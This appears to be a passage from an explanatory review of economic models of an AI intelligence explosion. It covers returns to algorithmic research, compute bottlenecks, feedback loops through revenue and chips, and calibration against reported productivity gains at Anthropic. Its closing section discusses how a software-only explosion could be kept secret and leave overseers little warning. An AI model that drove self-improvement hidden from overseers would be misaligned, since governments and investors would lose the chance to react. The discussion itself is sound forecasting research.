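The median for capability is well below the baseline because the input ranges for the substitutability of tasks and the distribution of task lengths extend much further down than up. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent, only capability improves fast enough, so slow efficiency progress prevents an explosion.

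Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, and different reasonable ranges would give a different share. It also makes no allowance for the chance that the model is wrong. The inputs come from years when people did most of the research, and some cover different periods. For example, growth in research staff is mostly measured from late 2022, while the estimate from the prices of open models covers April 2024 to November 2025.

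The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because it doesn't depend on whether either return is above 1. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws, and a reduction of about 6 percent would bring their baseline value down to the threshold of 1.

The rate of efficiency progress is the main source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Learning it exactly would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

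The four estimates behind this input differ widely. Using only the estimate from the prices of open models would raise the efficiency returns to 1.36. Using only the estimate that excludes gains from scale, about 9 percent a year, would lower them to 0.10. The 9 percent estimate is for training models rather than running them, but it is the closest of the four to what a company with a fixed supply of chips might experience.

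The estimate of returns depends almost as much on the choice of research input. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23 percent a year, and dividing by that rate would give returns of 4.4. Leading companies learn from outside research, so the right growth rate probably lies between the sector's and their own.

### The missing experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so its AI researchers never have to wait for chips to test an idea. The model can therefore show whether AI labour could grow fast enough to drive an explosion, but not whether that labour could run enough experiments.

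In Tadepalli's analysis, learning σ exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty. But σ there describes how easily one research task can replace another, and how easily AI labour can replace human labour. The model doesn't include the σ that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate, between research labour and experimental compute, so the 2 percent figure doesn't show that the dispute over labour and compute hardly matters.

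If experiments are a strong complement to labour, there is a third condition, that the supply of informative experiments also grows fast enough. Applying it to the same draws could only lower the 49 percent. The model also leaves out an explosion driven by AI systems with better research taste than any human. Such systems might raise the figure by getting more out of each experiment.

Ho and Whitfill's method gives a rough estimate of how much counting compute changes the returns. Tadepalli mentions that counting experimental compute as a research input, with a weight of two thirds, raises the growth of research inputs from 1.24 to about 1.66 doublings a year. This lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. If compute is fixed, σ is 1, and better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need, the returns fall to a third of 0.80, or about 0.27.

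## What changes if automation is partial and compute grows too?

People still do much of the work in AI research, and companies keep buying chips, but most of the conditions for an explosion with fixed compute assume that AI systems already do all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, contains a condition that applies at any stage of automation and an extended version in which better AI pays for more compute.

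### Adding up the feedback loops

The method treats AI research as a network of linked quantities. The strength of a link is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the other rises by one percent. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links.

Suppose a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 1 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent. This "core loop" has a strength of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Efficiency also affects research directly, through φ in the growth equation. If φ is 0.3, the two loops add up to 0.8. As with fixed compute, progress accelerates by itself only if the total is above 1.

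Improvements in AI capability can speed up research substantially while people still do part of the work, and full automation doesn't guarantee a large speedup.

Scarce compute affects the same link. If labour and experiments are complements, each improvement in AI speeds up research less than the last, because the added labour has fewer experiments to work with. In the CES example with ρ = −0.4, a hundredfold increase in labour cut the effect of one percent more labour from 0.5 to 0.14 percent. If the core loop weakened as much, the total would fall from 0.8 to 0.44. A shortage of people would have a similar effect if AI could help with only some research tasks. Measuring the link today can therefore show whether progress is accelerating now, but not whether it will keep accelerating.

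### Fifteen percent per point

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their estimate implies that doubling training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. They set the returns to research, r, at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, progress slows unless a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

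For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

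An average of 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. The staff were also judging their own work, not the whole company's research. If σ is 1 and labour's weight is one half, making labour four times as productive only doubles research effort, which is about 4 percent per point.

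But an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose staff were 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points (an invented figure) and four times as productive after all sixteen. Each of the last six points would then have raised productivity by about 18 percent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is one estimate in the paper, r is about 2 and the threshold falls to around 7 percent. With 2.5-fold growth, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. It would be higher still if better algorithms raised capability less than extra training compute does, which is possible because some algorithms only help in large models. The difference between 9 and 15 percent is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

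The paper also outlines a way to estimate the link from data on how well companies can trade training compute for inference compute. These data imply that one more point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. For a cost-minimising company, the effect on total research is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For the effect to reach 15 percent, the company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running them. No company publishes this share, but it was probably still low in 2026. At OpenAI, it must have been rising fast, because the share of research compute used for coding inference grew a hundredfold in six months.

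The calibration leaves out another loop, in which better algorithms make AI researchers cheaper to run. This loop could push the total above 1 even if the core loop alone is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues think it is currently weak, because METR's agents on the NanoGPT speedrun found few improvements after spending the first few thousand dollars.

### When AI pays for its own chips

Better AI systems can earn more money, which companies can spend on chips that improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback to their model. In the extended model, investment in compute and data rises in proportion to output, which can be the GDP of an economy or the revenue of one AI company.

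Progress accelerates by itself if three parts add up to more than 1. The table keeps the invented values from the earlier example and adds more invented ones. A 1 percent gain in capability raises output by 0.2 percent. A 1 percent increase in both training compute and data raises capability by 1 percent, and a 1 percent increase in both experimental and inference compute speeds up research by 0.4 percent.

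| Part of the condition | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI finds better algorithms | 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Output pays for training compute and data | 0.2 × 1 | 0.20 |
| Output pays for experimental and inference compute | 0.2 × 1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 1.03 |

The 0.7 is 1 − φ, which allows for ideas getting harder to find. The core loop alone falls short of 1, but the economic loops add just enough to reach it. The total would be below 1 if a 1 percent gain in capability raised output by less than about 0.18 percent.

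If labour and compute are complements, the economic loops matter more. Suppose AI labour has become so plentiful that better AI no longer speeds up research, and experimental compute has taken over labour's influence on research, so the 0.4 in the last part becomes 0.9. The core loop is then zero and the total falls to 0.46. Progress would accelerate only if a 1 percent gain in capability raised output by at least 0.44 percent. Strong complementarity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion once compute can grow, but it makes the explosion depend on how much money better AI brings in.

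Cunningham and colleagues leave calibrating these economic loops to future work, but the growth rates they collect allow a rough guess. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. If better models caused all the revenue growth, each 1 percent gain in effective compute raised revenue by about 0.42 percent. If r is 1 and compute makes up two thirds of research spending, the two economic parts are 0.42 and 0.28. The core loop from the 9 percent estimate, cut to a third to reflect labour's weight, is 0.19, which brings the total to 0.89.

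Some of the revenue growth certainly came from customers finding more uses for models they already had. If better models caused only half of the growth, the total is 0.54. This guess is too crude to show whether the true total is above or below 1, but it suggests that the economic loops may already be stronger than the core loop.

AI companies currently pay for much of their expansion with investors' money rather than revenue. This can speed up the loop, since a company can buy chips before it has earned the revenue to pay for them. But the loop can also break if investors stop believing the revenue will come.

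The economic loops also need AI that is useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities, such as improving code whose results a computer can check. AI could then get much better at finding algorithms without generating much more revenue. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

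### Compute that grows anyway

Growing compute can also keep research going without an explosion. In the earlier example with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and labour and compute as complements, each doubling of efficiency eventually took 41 percent longer than the last because the number of chips was fixed. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company's compute grew at that rate, its efficiency would eventually double at a steady rate of about 2.4 times a year.

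At that pace, the 17 doublings in Davidson's definition of a software intelligence explosion would take about seven years. If σ were 1 instead, with γ at 0.5, the same growth in compute would support about 8 doublings a year, and the 17 would take about two years. Neither case is an explosion, but how well labour replaces compute still greatly affects the speed of progress.

How long compute can keep growing like this depends mostly on spending. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year. In the example with complements, efficiency growth would then settle at about 0.8 doublings a year instead of 2.4.

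Compute spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. Anthropic's compute bill is nearly $10 billion a quarter. After five more years of such growth, it would be about $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of current US output. AI would have to enlarge the economy a great deal to pay for that.

Power and chip supply could slow the growth sooner. If chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year (an illustrative figure), a 3.3-fold increase in computing capacity needs about 2.4 times as much electricity. Companies would have to build power stations, grid connections and chip factories at a similar pace, and each takes years. Local opposition is another obstacle. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

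Genewein and colleagues think effective compute might nevertheless keep growing without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, when it would be about a thousand times what it is today. They point to current investment in energy and very large data centres. But they consider it equally possible that today's methods will reach their limits by then.

A slowdown in compute would also matter if better algorithms need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

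C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't change capability, because the company doesn't have the compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T raises capability fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the real limit may be less strict. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

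### Better chips as well as better software

AI systems could also increase computing power by designing better chips. This idea is older than most of the work on software loops. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 modelled AI speeding up hardware progress.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates r for three loops: better software, better chip technology, and more chip production using robots. Its estimate for chip technology starts at about 5. The paper reduces this to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, doubles it because more computing power also lets companies train more capable AI, and then lowers it to about 4 because improvements are getting harder to find. For chip production, the paper expects r to be above 1, because twice as many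 robots can build twice as many new ones, and the robots' design would also improve.

| Loop | r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance in combination with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The chances rise down the last column because the values of r add up. AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power. If doubling cumulative research effort produces 0.7 doublings of efficiency and 0.6 doublings of computing power, it produces 1.3 doublings of AI labour. The two loops can therefore accelerate together even if each would slow down alone.

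These estimates are rough guesses, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The adjustment for the 60 percent share treats σ as 1 in hardware research. If chip designers need test chips and laboratory work that extra thinking can't replace, r for chip technology would be lower. The estimates also cover how much each loop produces but not how long it takes, which matters because a better chip design doesn't help AI researchers until the chips are made.

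Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for explosive growth when many fields of research are linked. Progress in one field can speed up research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

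Suppose there are only two fields, software and hardware, and no economic loop. A 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8 percent and hardware research by 0.3 percent. A 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.7 percent and software research by 0.3 percent. Each field's effect on its own research is below 1, by 0.2 for software and 0.3 for hardware. Growth explodes if the product of these two shortfalls is smaller than the product of the two cross-field effects. Here the shortfalls multiply to 0.06 and the cross-field effects to 0.09, so growth explodes.

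In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other fields. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This suggests that a little automation in other fields could have a large effect, but the simulation assumes AI already does all software research, which no company has achieved.

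### Speed and warning time

An intelligence explosion that depends on new chips would probably be slower than a software-only one, because each round of the feedback loop takes longer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for infectious diseases. This number compares how much a gain in AI's research ability speeds up later research with how much harder that research has become. If it is above 1, small gains grow from one round to the next.

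However much research a company does, a gain can't grow by more than the reproduction number in each round. The table shows the shortest time in which a gain could double, for a software loop that takes three months and a chip loop that takes two years. (These durations are illustrative.)

| Reproduction number | Three-month loop | Two-year loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 22 months | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 3.4 years |
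| 2 | 3 months | 2 years |

Even a strong chip loop would take years to produce a large acceleration, unless robots or better designs made construction much faster.

The chip loop would also be easier for outsiders to see, because chip factories, power stations and data centres are visible years before they are finished, while a company can keep a software improvement secret. Governments could refuse permits or restrict exports, and investors could withdraw their money. A software-only explosion might leave them only months to react, and they might not know it had begun.

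It would be harder to tell when research had become self-amplifying. When the reproduction number is only slightly above 1, as Burtsev points out, the gains grow so slowly that they look like ordinary fast progress. A company can also make fast progress with a number below 1 just by spending more on research. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to measure the feedback's strength over several generations of AI systems, because the slope of a benchmark graph isn't enough.

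Measurements at one company could also miss an explosion that involves several. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to a gain 0.7 times as large in its own next AI system and 0.4 times as large in the other company's. Each company's effect on itself is below the threshold of 1, but the total effect across both is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. A calibration based only on Anthropic's data could therefore fall below the threshold even if the industry were above it.

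The explosion could still be fast even if data centres are slow to build. If labour and compute are complements, a shortage of chips weakens the software loop, and a large increase in chips can strengthen it again. The loop's strength might then rise above 1 only after years of construction, and the fastest part of the explosion would begin when the new chips were already running.
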